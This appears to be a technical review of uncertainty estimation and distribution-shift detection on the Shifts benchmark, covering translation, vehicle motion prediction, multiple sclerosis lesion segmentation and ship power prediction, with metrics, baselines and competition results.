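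Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length of the output, then subtracting the predicted score from the actual one. If the line is 0.60 − 0.01 × length, a 16-word Reddit sentence with a score of 0.50 and a 25-word news sentence with a score of 0.41 both lie 0.06 above it, so their corrected scores are the same. The correction consistently improved the ranking of translations by quality. Applying it to the Shifts data would show how much of the shift detection remains after correcting for length.

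A newer test set, designed to measure translation quality, would allow an even closer comparison. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) presents English Reddit sentences with manually normalised versions and reference translations in five languages. The two versions of a sentence have the same content, so a difference between their uncertainty scores would mostly reflect the informal writing.

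### Disagreement and distance as alternatives

The Shifts baseline results for translation include no measure of knowledge uncertainty. Malinin and Gales had already compared the two kinds of uncertainty on English-to-German translation, using ten networks trained largely on formal text. The table shows ROC-AUC for separating four kinds of shifted input from ordinary news.

| Shifted input | Total uncertainty | RMI |
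|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| English with the words shuffled | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| French | 21.7% | 79.6% |
| German | 34.9% | 89.2% |

When the input was already in French or German, the networks often copied it to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower on foreign text than on English. Copying affected RMI much less, so RMI still detected most of these inputs. On audiobook transcripts, the mildest shift and probably the closest to Reddit comments, RMI had almost no advantage.

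Total uncertainty was again better than RMI for detecting errors, with a prediction-rejection ratio of 45.8 compared with 28.9. An entropy-based version of total uncertainty reached only 28.1. It includes the probabilities of tokens that the ensemble did not choose, and these probabilities are only weakly related to the quality of the translation it produced.

Leaving dropout on is another way to measure disagreement, and it takes less compute. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), translation models run normally gave almost the same average log-probability per token on familiar text (−0.440) as on text from another domain (−0.445). With dropout left on, the averages were further apart, at −0.592 and −0.685.

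Distances between features can work better than likelihood or disagreement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) averages a translation network's internal features over each input sentence. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the training sentences and subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text. The resulting score is high when a sentence looks more like the general web than like the training data.

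On Reddit comments, this relative distance reached a ROC-AUC of 94.3% for an English-to-French model, compared with 63.3% for perplexity and 66.8% for the plain distance. Most of the gain over perplexity therefore came from the web text, which stands in for the unknown shifted data, much like the second model in the corrected density scores discussed earlier. The web text did not help on legal text, where the relative distance reached only 38.9%. Ren and colleagues note that the legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set.

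Perplexity scored only 35.9% on subtitles, so the model was usually more confident on them than on familiar text. Subtitles tend to be short, which suggests that short sentences do not always raise a per-token score.

Ren and colleagues also tested COMET, a *quality estimation* model that learns from human ratings to judge a translation without a reference. It reached 72.4% on Reddit but between 44% and 63% on the other eight test sets. A good translation of an unfamiliar sentence should still get a good rating, so these results are not a fault in a tool for judging quality. For deciding which outputs to show a user, they found that perplexity worked reasonably well on familiar inputs, but combining it with their distance score worked much better under shift.

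In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) reused the Reddit sentences from Shifts. They used ensembles of five copies of mBART, a network pretrained on many languages, and found Reddit the hardest of their shifts to detect. For English-to-German models, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 75% and clearly beat the ensemble scores. For English-to-Russian models, it reached 72%, slightly below some other scores. The advantage of distance over likelihood therefore depends on the model and the language pair, even when the shifted sentences are the same.

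In one of their examples, an English-to-Russian model mistranslated the gaming term "boss fight" as something like "boss of the fight". The likelihood score indicated very high certainty, while the distance score was fairly high.

### When uncertainty is the right answer

Most of this work treats high uncertainty as a warning about quality. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) points out that such work usually assumes a single correct translation, and studies sentences that have more than one. For example, an English sentence may not specify a person's gender where Spanish requires a masculine or feminine form. An unbiased model should then be uncertain between the two forms, but it should be certain if the sentence uses "she" for the person.

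The study samples several translations and measures how much their meanings differ, so rewordings don't count as uncertainty. These measures captured the variation in gender caused by stereotypes and other cues. For an ambiguous sentence, low uncertainty can be a sign of bias, and an alarm that treats every high score as a likely error would flag a model that correctly left the gender open.

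## Vehicle motion prediction: useful error ranking, near-chance shift detection

A traffic prediction model, like a translation model, often has to allow for several reasonable answers, although the recording shows only one. In the vehicle track of the Shifts competition, the uncertainty scores ranked errors well but barely distinguished new cities from the training city.

### Five seconds seen, five seconds predicted

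Yandex's self-driving cars recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Tel Aviv, Modiin and Ann Arbor. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts a vehicle's path over the next five, as 25 positions 0.2 seconds apart. Its inputs are the positions and movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and a detailed map with lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights. For the baseline models, the organisers drew each scene from above as a 17-layer image covering 128 by 128 metres.

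The 388,406 training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather and contain about 5.6 million vehicles whose full path is known. The evaluation set has 26,865 scenes from the same conditions and 9,939 shifted ones (6,617 from Ann Arbor and 3,322 from Tel Aviv). The shifted scenes include rain, sleet and snow. The evaluation set leaves out Moscow scenes with precipitation, so it can't be used to measure how much of the shift comes from the weather alone. The shifted scenes make up 27% of the evaluation scenes but only 20% of the predictions, judging by how the published averages combine.

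### Robust Imitative Planning

The baseline, Robust Imitative Planning, adapts an ensemble method for planning a self-driving car's own route. Malinin and colleagues tried it with two kinds of network, a behavioural cloning model and a deep imitative model. Both predict a normal distribution for the vehicle's next position, one step at a time. For each vehicle, the method works as follows:

1. Each ensemble member proposes ten trajectories, so five members propose 50.
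2. Every member computes the log-probability of every trajectory, including those that other members proposed.
3. The method averages the members' log-probabilities to give each trajectory one score.
4. It keeps the five trajectories with the highest scores.
5. It averages these five scores and reverses the sign, which gives one uncertainty value for the vehicle.
6. A softmax turns the five scores into weights.

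Suppose two members give one trajectory log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and another −9 and −15. Averaging gives the trajectories scores of −11 and −12, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the vehicle's uncertainty is 11.5. A more cautious version subtracts the standard deviation each time it averages. The scores become −12 and −15, with the second falling further because the members disagree more about that trajectory, and the uncertainty rises to 15.

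The uncertainty value is closer to total uncertainty than to knowledge uncertainty. It rises when every ensemble member predicts a wide range of movements, because each trajectory then has a low probability. It also rises when the other members assign low probability to one member's proposed trajectories.

### Why average distance rewards driving straight on

The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the 25 steps. A prediction made of several weighted trajectories can be scored by the weighted average of their ADEs. Each trajectory adds a separate term to the expected error, so the expected score is best when all of them follow the same path, the one with the lowest expected distance from the path the driver takes. As Malinin and colleagues point out, at a T-junction this path can go straight on, between the left and right turns.

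They illustrate the problem with positions on a line. A vehicle ends up near 10 or near −10 with equal probability, with noise of variance 1 around each. One model predicts both places with equal weight, and another predicts only the midpoint, 0. They give errors of 201.5 for the first model and 101.5 for the second, so the useless prediction seems twice as good. However, these values fit squared distance, whereas ADE uses plain distance. The exact expected errors are:

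| Measure | Both places predicted | Only the midpoint predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 201 | 101 |
| Plain distance | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| cNLL | 1.19 | 50.5 |

With plain distance, the midpoint scores only slightly better. Plain distance is a bigger problem when one turn is more common. If 60% of vehicles go to −10 and the noise is negligible, predicting only −10 gives an expected error of 8, predicting both places with the correct weights gives 9.6, and predicting the midpoint gives 10. Plain distance therefore rewards a model for ignoring the less common turn, which a self-driving car still needs to account for.

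The organisers introduced the *corrected negative log-likelihood*, or cNLL, to avoid this. It treats each trajectory as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction. If y_t is the true position at step t, s_t,d is the position in trajectory d, and c_d is that trajectory's weight, then

cNLL = −ln Σ_d c_d exp(−½ Σ_t ‖y_t − s_t,d‖²)

The correction subtracts a constant so that a perfect prediction scores zero. Because the sum over trajectories is inside the logarithm, one good trajectory is enough for a low error. If the model gives it a weight of one half, the doubt about the other turn costs at most ln 2, or 0.69. In the example, predicting both places is therefore far better than predicting the midpoint. (The published values, 1.09 and 50.75, differ slightly from the exact ones, probably because they come from random samples.)

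Squared distances add up over the 25 steps, so cNLL grows quickly. A single trajectory that is one metre off in both directions at every step scores 25, the benchmark's limit for an acceptable prediction, and one that is three metres off in both directions scores 225. A small share of badly predicted vehicles can therefore dominate the average.

### Good at errors, near chance at shift

The table shows the baseline's results on the evaluation data. R-AUC (lower is better) uses cNLL as the error, so a random uncertainty score gives an R-AUC of half the average cNLL.

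| Model | cNLL, in-domain | cNLL, shifted | R-AUC | R-AUC with a random score | ROC-AUC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One behavioural cloning model | 60.20 | 98.82 | 12.91 | 33.97 | 52.8% |
| Five behavioural cloning models | 57.75 | 95.00 | 10.57 | 32.60 | 52.1% |
| One deep imitative model | 50.50 | 76.00 | 14.32 | 27.80 | 51.8% |
| Five deep imitative models | 51.19 | 78.85 | 15.16 | 28.37 | 50.9% |

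Every model made much larger errors in the new cities, but none of the uncertainty scores detected the shift much better than guessing. The same scores ranked errors well. For the ensemble of five behavioural cloning models, the ranking worked nearly as well in the new cities as in Moscow, with R-AUC at 35% and 32%, respectively, of what a random score would give.

Behavioural cloning had a higher average error than the deep imitative model but a lower R-AUC, so its uncertainty scores were more informative. Using five behavioural cloning models instead of one lowered R-AUC by 18% but average error by only 4%, so most of the drop in R-AUC came from better ranking. Using five models also made shift detection slightly worse.

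Malinin and colleagues got slightly better results when they also left dropout on in the ensemble's members, with a best R-AUC of 9.39 and a best ROC-AUC of 54.5% for detecting shift. On the development data, some ensembles without dropout had a ROC-AUC below 50%, the lowest being 46.7%.

As in the other two tracks, a score that detected shift perfectly would have had a worse R-AUC than the baseline's own score. With the predictions of the five behavioural cloning models, a score that only separated Moscow from the new cities would have an R-AUC of 29.6, almost three times the ensemble's 10.57.

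### Is noise the explanation?

Malinin and colleagues suggest that shift detection was weak because data uncertainty is high everywhere. This is plausible for a score that mixes data and model uncertainty, since a Moscow driver who might turn either way can score higher than one driving steadily through Ann Arbor.

The mix of vehicle movements probably matters too. In the evaluation scenes, Yandex tagged 433,576 vehicles as stationary, 413,920 as moving forward and only about 56,000 as moving left or right. Suppose half of all vehicles are parked and predicted without error. A score that only separated parked vehicles from moving ones would then have half the R-AUC of a random score. If parked vehicles were equally common in every city, its ROC-AUC for detecting shift would be exactly 50%. A score can therefore rank errors well by separating easy movements from difficult ones, even if it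 doesn't depend on the city at all.

The choice of scenes may also have made the shift between cities harder to detect. Yandex favoured scenes where its own prediction system made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes are probably harder than ordinary Moscow traffic. A score that rises with difficulty would then be high on many familiar scenes.

But the baseline experiments don't test this explanation directly, because they include no score for disagreement alone. The weather data are also noisy, yet measures of knowledge uncertainty detected the shift well there, while total uncertainty did not. The closest thing to a test on the vehicle data is the cautious version of the baseline, which penalises disagreement. It lowered ROC-AUC from 52.1% to 51.4% for the ensemble of five behavioural cloning models, and raised it from 53.2% to 54.5% when dropout was left on. These changes are small and inconsistent,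 so they give little reason to expect that scoring disagreement separately would have made shift detection much better.

### Better predictions won the competition

According to Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the organisers ranked the entries by R-AUC, with cNLL as the error, and gave ROC-AUC for shift detection only as extra information. The table compares the leading entries with the baseline. Minimum ADE is the error, in metres, of the closest of the five trajectories.

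| Entry | R-AUC | Average cNLL | R-AUC as a share of the random value | Minimum ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBTeam | 2.571 | 15.68 | 33% | 0.53 |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev | 2.619 | 15.60 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Gilles and colleagues (unranked) | 3.45 | 24.63 | 28% | 0.54 |
| NTU team | 8.637 | 61.86 | 28% | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 10.572 | 65.15 | 32% | 0.82 |

SBTeam's average error and R-AUC were both 76% lower than the baseline's. Its uncertainty score therefore ranked errors about as well as the baseline's, relative to a random score, and nearly all of the reduction in R-AUC came from better predictions. The same is true of the second-placed entry. This comparison is approximate because the best possible R-AUC also depends on how unequal the errors are.

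*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes SBTeam's winning model. A vision transformer takes a top-down image of the scene and processes it as a set of patches. A second transformer then produces five weighted trajectories and an uncertainty score. The team trained the score to predict the model's negative log-likelihood, so it estimates error, and there is no particular reason to expect it to change in a new city.

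Alexey Pustynnikov and Dmitry Eremeev took second place. As Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) explain in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, they represented lanes, crosswalks and past movements as a graph instead of an image, and used only half of the training data. A separate network computed the uncertainty with a *spectral-normalized Gaussian process* (SNGP). This replaces the last layer of a network with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance should be higher for inputs with features unlike those in the training data. If φ is a list of 2,048 random cosine features of the scene and Σ is the covariance of the layer's weights, the score is

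U = φᵀ Σ φ

Their own comparison shows that better predictions can lower R-AUC even when the uncertainty method stays the same. Adding a transformer decoder to the prediction model, but not to the uncertainty network, reduced average cNLL from 17.04 to 15.60 and R-AUC from 2.942 to 2.619. SBTeam had a slightly higher average cNLL than theirs but a lower R-AUC, so it won first place through better error ranking. Better ranking does not explain either team's large lead over the baseline.

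Both teams trained their trajectories directly on the likelihood that cNLL measures, whereas the baseline's members learned a single normal distribution for each step. This difference probably explains part of the large drop in cNLL. The change of measure rewarded spreading trajectories over several possible movements, which lowers cNLL but raises weighted ADE. SBTeam's closest trajectory was much better than the baseline's, but the team's weighted ADE was worse, at 1.85 metres compared with 1.08.

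The third-place team, from National Taiwan University, kept Robust Imitative Planning but replaced the network that processes the image, added an attention layer, and added two distance errors to the training loss (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*). Their weighted ADE of 1.02 metres was the best of the three prizewinners, but their average cNLL was only 5% below the baseline's. If R-AUC had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 10.0. It fell to 8.637, so about 70% of the team's improvement in R-AUC seems to have come from better ranking of the errors.

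The entry by Thomas Gilles and colleagues would have placed third on R-AUC, but it received an honourable mention instead of a prize. *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction* (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) later tested two recent prediction methods on Shifts and three other driving datasets, and proposed an uncertainty score to improve performance across datasets. The score comes from a single model's heatmap of the vehicle's possible future positions, so it doesn't require an ensemble.

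The leading entries were still not good shift detectors. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, list leaderboard ROC-AUC values of 53.1% for SBTeam and 54.0% for Pustynnikov and Eremeev. The second figure is surprising because Pustynnikov and Eremeev used an SNGP, which should respond to unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that their model can detect such inputs, but their evidence is that its uncertainty rises with cNLL, which measures prediction error.

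One possible reason is that the network's features described the vehicle's movement more than its surroundings. In a plot of these features, stationary, forward-moving and turning vehicles formed clearly separate groups. Turns are rare in every city, so a turning vehicle may be both far from most training examples and hard to predict. The score would then rank errors well, even though it measures distance from the training data.

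### Separate scores for error and shift

Wiederer and colleagues used separate scores for detecting shift and predicting errors, both computed from the same features of one prediction network. For shift, they fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to the training features and flagged vehicles whose features had low density under that mixture. For errors, they trained a small network to predict the logarithm of the weighted ADE. The table compares these scores with others on the same predictions. R-AUC in this table uses weighted ADE, so its values are not comparable with those above. A random score gives an R-AUC of 0.536, and a perfect score gives 0.190.

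| Score | ROC-AUC for shift | R-AUC | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 56.8% | 0.440 | 28% |
| Averaged confidence | 54.6% | 0.440 | 28% |
| SNGP variance | 52.6% | 0.265 | 78% |
| Predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 | 88% |

The predicted error achieves 88% of the possible improvement over a random ranking, but it hardly detects the shift. Feature density is the best shift detector but one of the two worst error detectors. This strongly supports using separate scores, and the two extra modules increase the running time by only 5%. However, a shift-detection ROC-AUC of 56.8% is still too low for reliable warnings about single vehicles.

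This result also weakens the explanation that noise hid the shift. A driver's unpredictable choice doesn't directly raise a score based on the density of the inputs' features, yet this score detected the shift only slightly better than the others did. Perhaps most vehicles in the new cities resemble those in Moscow, or perhaps the network discards features that differ between cities because they don't help it predict movement. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Wiederer and colleagues also chose the number of normal distributions that detected shift best on the development scenes, so the density score benefited somewhat from examples of other shifts.

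They criticise cNLL for fixing the variance at 1, when a model may have good reason to predict a wide spread for one vehicle and a narrow one for another. To compare their method with the competition entries, they trained a version with fixed variance. Its average cNLL was 11.25 in Moscow and 14.74 in the new cities, its R-AUC was 2.207, and its ROC-AUC for shift was 59.3%. Its R-AUC is 14% lower than SBTeam's, but its average error is about 24% lower, so better predictions explain the whole improvement. Relative to a random score, its ranking of errors was slightly worse than SBTeam's.

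### Training uncertainty to follow the error

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, changed the training of the baseline models so that their confidence would match their accuracy. They divide predictions into four groups, according to whether the ADE is below 1.6 metres and whether the log-likelihood, which measures certainty, is above a threshold. The share of predictions with appropriate confidence is

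EaU = (accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all predictions

A network can't be trained on counts directly because they change in jumps, so Kose and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. They add −ln EaU, multiplied by a constant, to the usual loss, and give predictions that are both accurate and certain three times the normal weight.

For a single behavioural cloning model, the correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.48 to 0.57, and ROC-AUC for detecting inaccurate predictions rose from 76% to 81%. R-AUC, measured with weighted ADE, fell from 0.416 to 0.330, while the average error fell only from 1.481 to 1.456 metres. More accurate predictions therefore account for less than a tenth of the drop in R-AUC, unlike in the winning competition entries. For the deep imitative model, they account for about a fifth.

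Without the triple weight, the behavioural cloning model's average error rose to 1.880 metres, even though its R-AUC improved to 0.355. A developer looking only at R-AUC would have accepted a model that predicted paths 27% less accurately. Kose and colleagues report better error ranking on both familiar and shifted scenes, but they don't test whether the new uncertainty scores can be used to distinguish the two.

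### Other datasets and later methods

Uncertainty responded more clearly to a change of location in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023), which trained a deep ensemble on each of six datasets of road intersections and tested each ensemble on all six. Changing the dataset strongly affected accuracy, and the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty indicated the shifts between datasets. This comparison uses results for whole datasets, whereas the Shifts ROC-AUC measures how well a score classifies individual vehicles. Averages over many vehicles can differ clearly even if the individual scores overlap almost completely. The result is therefore compatible with near-chance detection on Shifts, but it suggests that measuring knowledge uncertainty separately would be worthwhile there.

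Newer methods mostly try to make uncertainty estimates more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) combines a Gaussian process layer with prior knowledge of driving rules. Its model is called SHIFT but is unrelated to the Yandex benchmark. On the full dataset, the model clearly improved calibration, the match between estimated and actual uncertainty. The researchers also measured how much its performance fell in locations it had not trained on.

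*CUQDS* adds a Gaussian process to an existing prediction model, with a training term that reduces the estimated uncertainty. It then recalibrates that uncertainty while the model is running, to allow for shift between the training and test data. This correction suits vehicle motion because a car can observe another vehicle's true path a few seconds after predicting it. Recalibration can keep the size of the estimated uncertainty realistic in a new city, even if a single vehicle's score isn't enough to tell that the city is new.

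## Brain scans and ship power: tests where the site or the sea changes

In *Shifts 2.0* (2022), the Shifts organisers and new partners added the tasks of outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans and predicting how much power a cargo ship's engine delivers. Shifts Project's *Shifts Challenge 2022* (2022) announced a competition with a track for each task. The listed goals for both tracks are good predictions under shift and uncertainty estimates that reveal errors. Detecting the shift itself is not a listed goal.

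### Brain scans from six cities

Doctors track multiple sclerosis partly by measuring lesions in the brain's white matter. The model receives a 3D magnetic resonance scan taken with two settings, one of which makes lesions appear bright. It labels each voxel, a small cube of the image, as lesion or healthy tissue.

According to *Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation*, differences in contrast and noise between scanners harm a scan's diagnostic value more than any other factor. The sites in *Shifts 2.0* also differ in resolution and in their rules for marking lesions.

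| Site | Scanner and field strength | Original voxel size (mm) | Training scans | Test scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens Verio, 3 T | 0.50 × 0.50 × 1.10 | 8 | 5 |
| Bordeaux | GE Discovery, 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.90 | 5 | 2 |
| Lyon | Siemens Aera, 1.5 T | 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.25 | 10 (both scanners) | 17 (both scanners) |
| | Philips Ingenia, 3 T | 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.70 | | |
| Best | Philips Medical, 3 T | 0.82 × 0.82 × 2.20 | 10 | 9 |
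| Ljubljana | Siemens Magnetom Trio, 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.80 | 0 | 25 |
| Lausanne | Siemens Magnetom Trio, 3 T | 1.00 × 1.00 × 1.20 | 0 | 74 |

The first four sites also supply seven scans for tuning. Scans from Ljubljana form the shifted development set, and those from Lausanne form the shifted evaluation set. Lausanne's patients may withdraw their data at any time, so its scans stay hidden and researchers submit their models to be tested on them.

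Patients at the new sites also have smaller lesions on average. The mean volume (total lesion volume divided by the number of lesions) is about 0.17 millilitres in the training scans, 0.12 in Ljubljana and 0.06 in Lausanne. Errors at the new sites may therefore come from lesion size as well as from unfamiliar scanners.

### From voxels to one number

The usual measure of overlap between predicted and true lesions is the Dice score. If TP is the number of lesion voxels the model finds, FP the number of healthy voxels it marks by mistake and FN the number of lesion voxels it misses, then

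Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Dice tends to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue. Suppose two scans have a million voxels each, with 1,000 lesion voxels in the first and 2,000 in the second. In each scan, the model finds 80% of the lesion voxels and wrongly marks 400 healthy voxels as lesion. Dice is 0.73 for the first scan and 0.80 for the second, although the model performs equally well on both.

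*Shifts 2.0* corrects for this with a normalised score, nDSC, which multiplies FP by

k = 999f / (1 − f)

where f is the share of voxels that are lesion. The factor is about 1 for the first scan and 2 for the second, so both get an nDSC of 0.73.

To evaluate uncertainty, the researchers rank the voxels in each scan by uncertainty and replace the predicted labels with the true ones, starting with the most uncertain. R-AUC is the area between the resulting nDSC curve and a perfect score. For a single network, a voxel's uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction. For an ensemble, it is reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement between the networks. The ranking compares voxels only within the same scan, so if a new scanner doubled the uncertainty of every voxel, R-AUC would not change. R-AUC therefore doesn't measure how well the uncertainty detects a new scanner.

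### A large fall in overlap

The main baseline is a 3D U-Net, a standard convolutional network for medical images. UNETR replaces its first half with a transformer. The table gives results in per cent; higher nDSC and lower R-AUC are better.

| Model | nDSC, in-domain | nDSC, Ljubljana | nDSC, Lausanne | R-AUC, in-domain | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One U-Net | 67.6 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
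| Five U-Nets | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| One U-Net trained with dropout | 63.9 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| The same with Monte Carlo dropout | 61.8 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| One UNETR | 69.3 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| Five UNETRs | 71.4 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

Both ensembles lost more than 11 points of nDSC in Lausanne and about 18 in Ljubljana. UNETR was about two points better than the U-Net, but it lost just as much at the new sites. For single networks in Lausanne, UNETR's one-point advantage was within the variation between training runs.

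The uncertainty scores improved much more than the predictions. In Lausanne, using five UNETRs instead of one reduced R-AUC by 55%, while the gap to a perfect nDSC shrank by only 6%. Monte Carlo dropout also lowered R-AUC, even though it made the predictions worse. The researchers take this as evidence that measuring knowledge uncertainty is valuable. But the comparison changes both the uncertainty measure and the number of predictions, so it doesn't show whether disagreement ranks errors better than the entropy of the same ensemble.

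Not every new hospital is as hard as these two. The researchers chose Ljubljana after leaving out each of the five public sites in turn and training on the rest. Leaving out Ljubljana caused the largest drop in score, but the models scored higher on scans from Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon, when each was left out, than on the in-domain test scans.

Replacing one of the training sites with Ljubljana raised the U-Net ensemble's nDSC in Lausanne from 57.5% to between 61.9% and 66.5%. The two cities use the same scanner model, which may explain part of the gain. However, an ensemble trained only on Ljubljana also did well in Rennes and Lyon, so the Ljubljana scans may simply be better training data.

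More recent methods still have trouble with new scanners. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) reports ordinary Dice scores of 0.48 to 0.67 across several methods and three collections from unseen scanners.

A model can also outline lesions well but miscount them. *Shifts 2.0* counted a predicted lesion as correct only if it overlapped enough with a real one. By this measure, the UNETR ensemble's F1 score fell from 35.6% in-domain to 18.9% in Lausanne. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* therefore proposes uncertainty scores for whole lesions that are calculated without the voxel scores. One of these performed best in a test on 58 patients from several centres.

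### A ship in rougher weather

The second task is to predict the power at a cargo ship's propeller shaft, in kilowatts, from measurements taken every minute. The features are the ship's depth in the water at bow and stern, its speed through the water, its acceleration, the wind and currents along and across its path, the wave height, and the time since its last cleaning in dry dock. The time since cleaning matters because marine growth on the hull gradually increases the power needed for a given speed.

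The researchers split the data by time and wind, which is also a proxy for sea conditions that the ship doesn't measure. The 530,706 training records cover the first 39.4 months after a cleaning, with winds below 19 knots. The shifted development set covers a later period of 6.6 months, with winds of 19 to 26 knots. The shifted evaluation set covers the most recent 18 months, with winds of 19 to 40 knots.

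The researchers used four kinds of baseline, each an ensemble of ten models that predict a mean and a variance. The four are ordinary networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational networks (which learn a distribution for each weight), and a symbolic model with built-in physics, such as the cubic relation between speed and power. The researchers ranked the predictions by total variance. The table again compares R-AUC with its value for a random score.

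| Ensemble | RMSE, in-domain (kW) | RMSE, shifted (kW) | R-AUC as a share of the random value, in-domain | The same, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 56% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,248 | 1,925 | 56% | 73% |
| Variational networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 54% | 78% |
| Symbolic model | 1,393 | 2,341 | 66% | 82% |

The errors grew by more than half, and the uncertainty scores became worse at ranking them. For the variational ensemble, R-AUC was 54% of its value under random ranking on familiar records, 63% on the milder development shift and 78% on the evaluation shift. But in the vehicle track, the scores ranked errors almost as well in new cities as in Moscow.

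The time since cleaning is enough to detect this shift without an uncertainty estimate. The ship wasn't cleaned during the period, so this time is longer for every shifted evaluation record than for any training record. A flag for records above the training range of that feature should have a ROC-AUC of 100%. If the flag replaced the variational ensemble's uncertainty score, R-AUC on the full evaluation set would be about 10.3 (in units of 100,000 kW²), worse than the ensemble's actual 9.1. For a single symbolic model, however, the flag would rank errors better than the model's own variance does, with an R-AUC of about 14.5 instead of 17.5.

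*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* tests on the shifted development set because public access to the official test set is restricted. Its results therefore apply to the milder shift.

### The same voyages with simulated power

The researchers made a second version of the dataset to control which factors affect the power. They kept the ship's recorded features but calculated the power using a physical model of resistance from water, wind, waves and marine growth. They added noise, part of which increases with the wind.

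On these data, the ordinary ensemble's error rose only from 1,076 to 1,099 kW under the same split by time and wind, compared with 1,264 to 1,928 kW on the real data. Stronger winds and a longer time since cleaning therefore barely increased the error when the features described everything relevant. Much of the real increase probably comes from things the features leave out, such as water temperature, salinity or a drifting sensor. That part would be concept shift, which a score based on the inputs can't detect. The relation between the features and power may also be more complicated on real ships than in the physical model, which would make extrapolation harder.

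Another set of 2.5 million records combines feature values at random, including combinations ships usually avoid, such as high speed in a storm. These matter for route planning, where a program searching for the cheapest route may choose unusual conditions precisely because the model wrongly predicts low power there.

The symbolic ensemble was the most accurate on this set, with an error of 1,204 kW compared with 1,427 kW for ordinary networks. But the ordinary networks' R-AUC of 4.20 was slightly better than the symbolic ensemble's 4.41. It was only 41% of the random value, so their variance identified many of their largest errors. Uncertainty therefore worked well when the shift appeared in the recorded features, although the errors on this set are also more unequal, which makes such a low percentage easier to reach.

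### A fetal scan and the question asked of it

A network's training task also affects which shifts its uncertainty can detect. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained networks on the same fetal ultrasound images for four different tasks. The task of clinical interest was to recognise whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The other three were to identify the scanner, the type of image and the mother's body-mass group. They combined each task with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, for a total of 160 networks.

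To test changes in image quality, Wong and colleagues used images of the same body parts from another site and from African clinics with less advanced scanners. The networks that identified the scanner detected the shift best on both collections with almost every uncertainty method. The researchers explain that identifying the scanner makes a network sensitive to texture and noise.

Networks trained to recognise body parts, however, were by far the best at detecting pictures of other body parts from the original collection. The scanner networks were slightly better when such pictures came from the other site, possibly because some of the images had been taken with different probes or settings. These results support Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier's features reflect its labels, but they also suggest a remedy, training a separate network on labels related to the expected shift.

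The scores that detected shift best were not the best for choosing which predictions to withhold. On the body-part task, withholding predictions based on the body-part networks' uncertainty generally gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than using the scanner networks' uncertainty. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a score by how well it detects shift if engineers will use it to decide when to retrain, and by how well it identifies predictions to withhold if it will be used to refer difficult images to a clinician.

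### When the outlines fail

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested whether uncertainty can still identify wrong pixels when image quality drops sharply. A U-Net outlined blood vessels in 20 retinal photographs with added noise and blur. The strong version of this degradation also reduced the resolution by a factor of four. ROC-AUC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from right ones. The last column shows how much the error rate fell when a person took over the most uncertain pixels in each image.

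| Image degradation | Dice | ROC-AUC for errors | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti points out that Dice fell by about 75% under strong degradation, while ROC-AUC fell by only 14%. However, guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and the margin above that fell by about 42%. Even the mild degradation removed most of the practical benefit.

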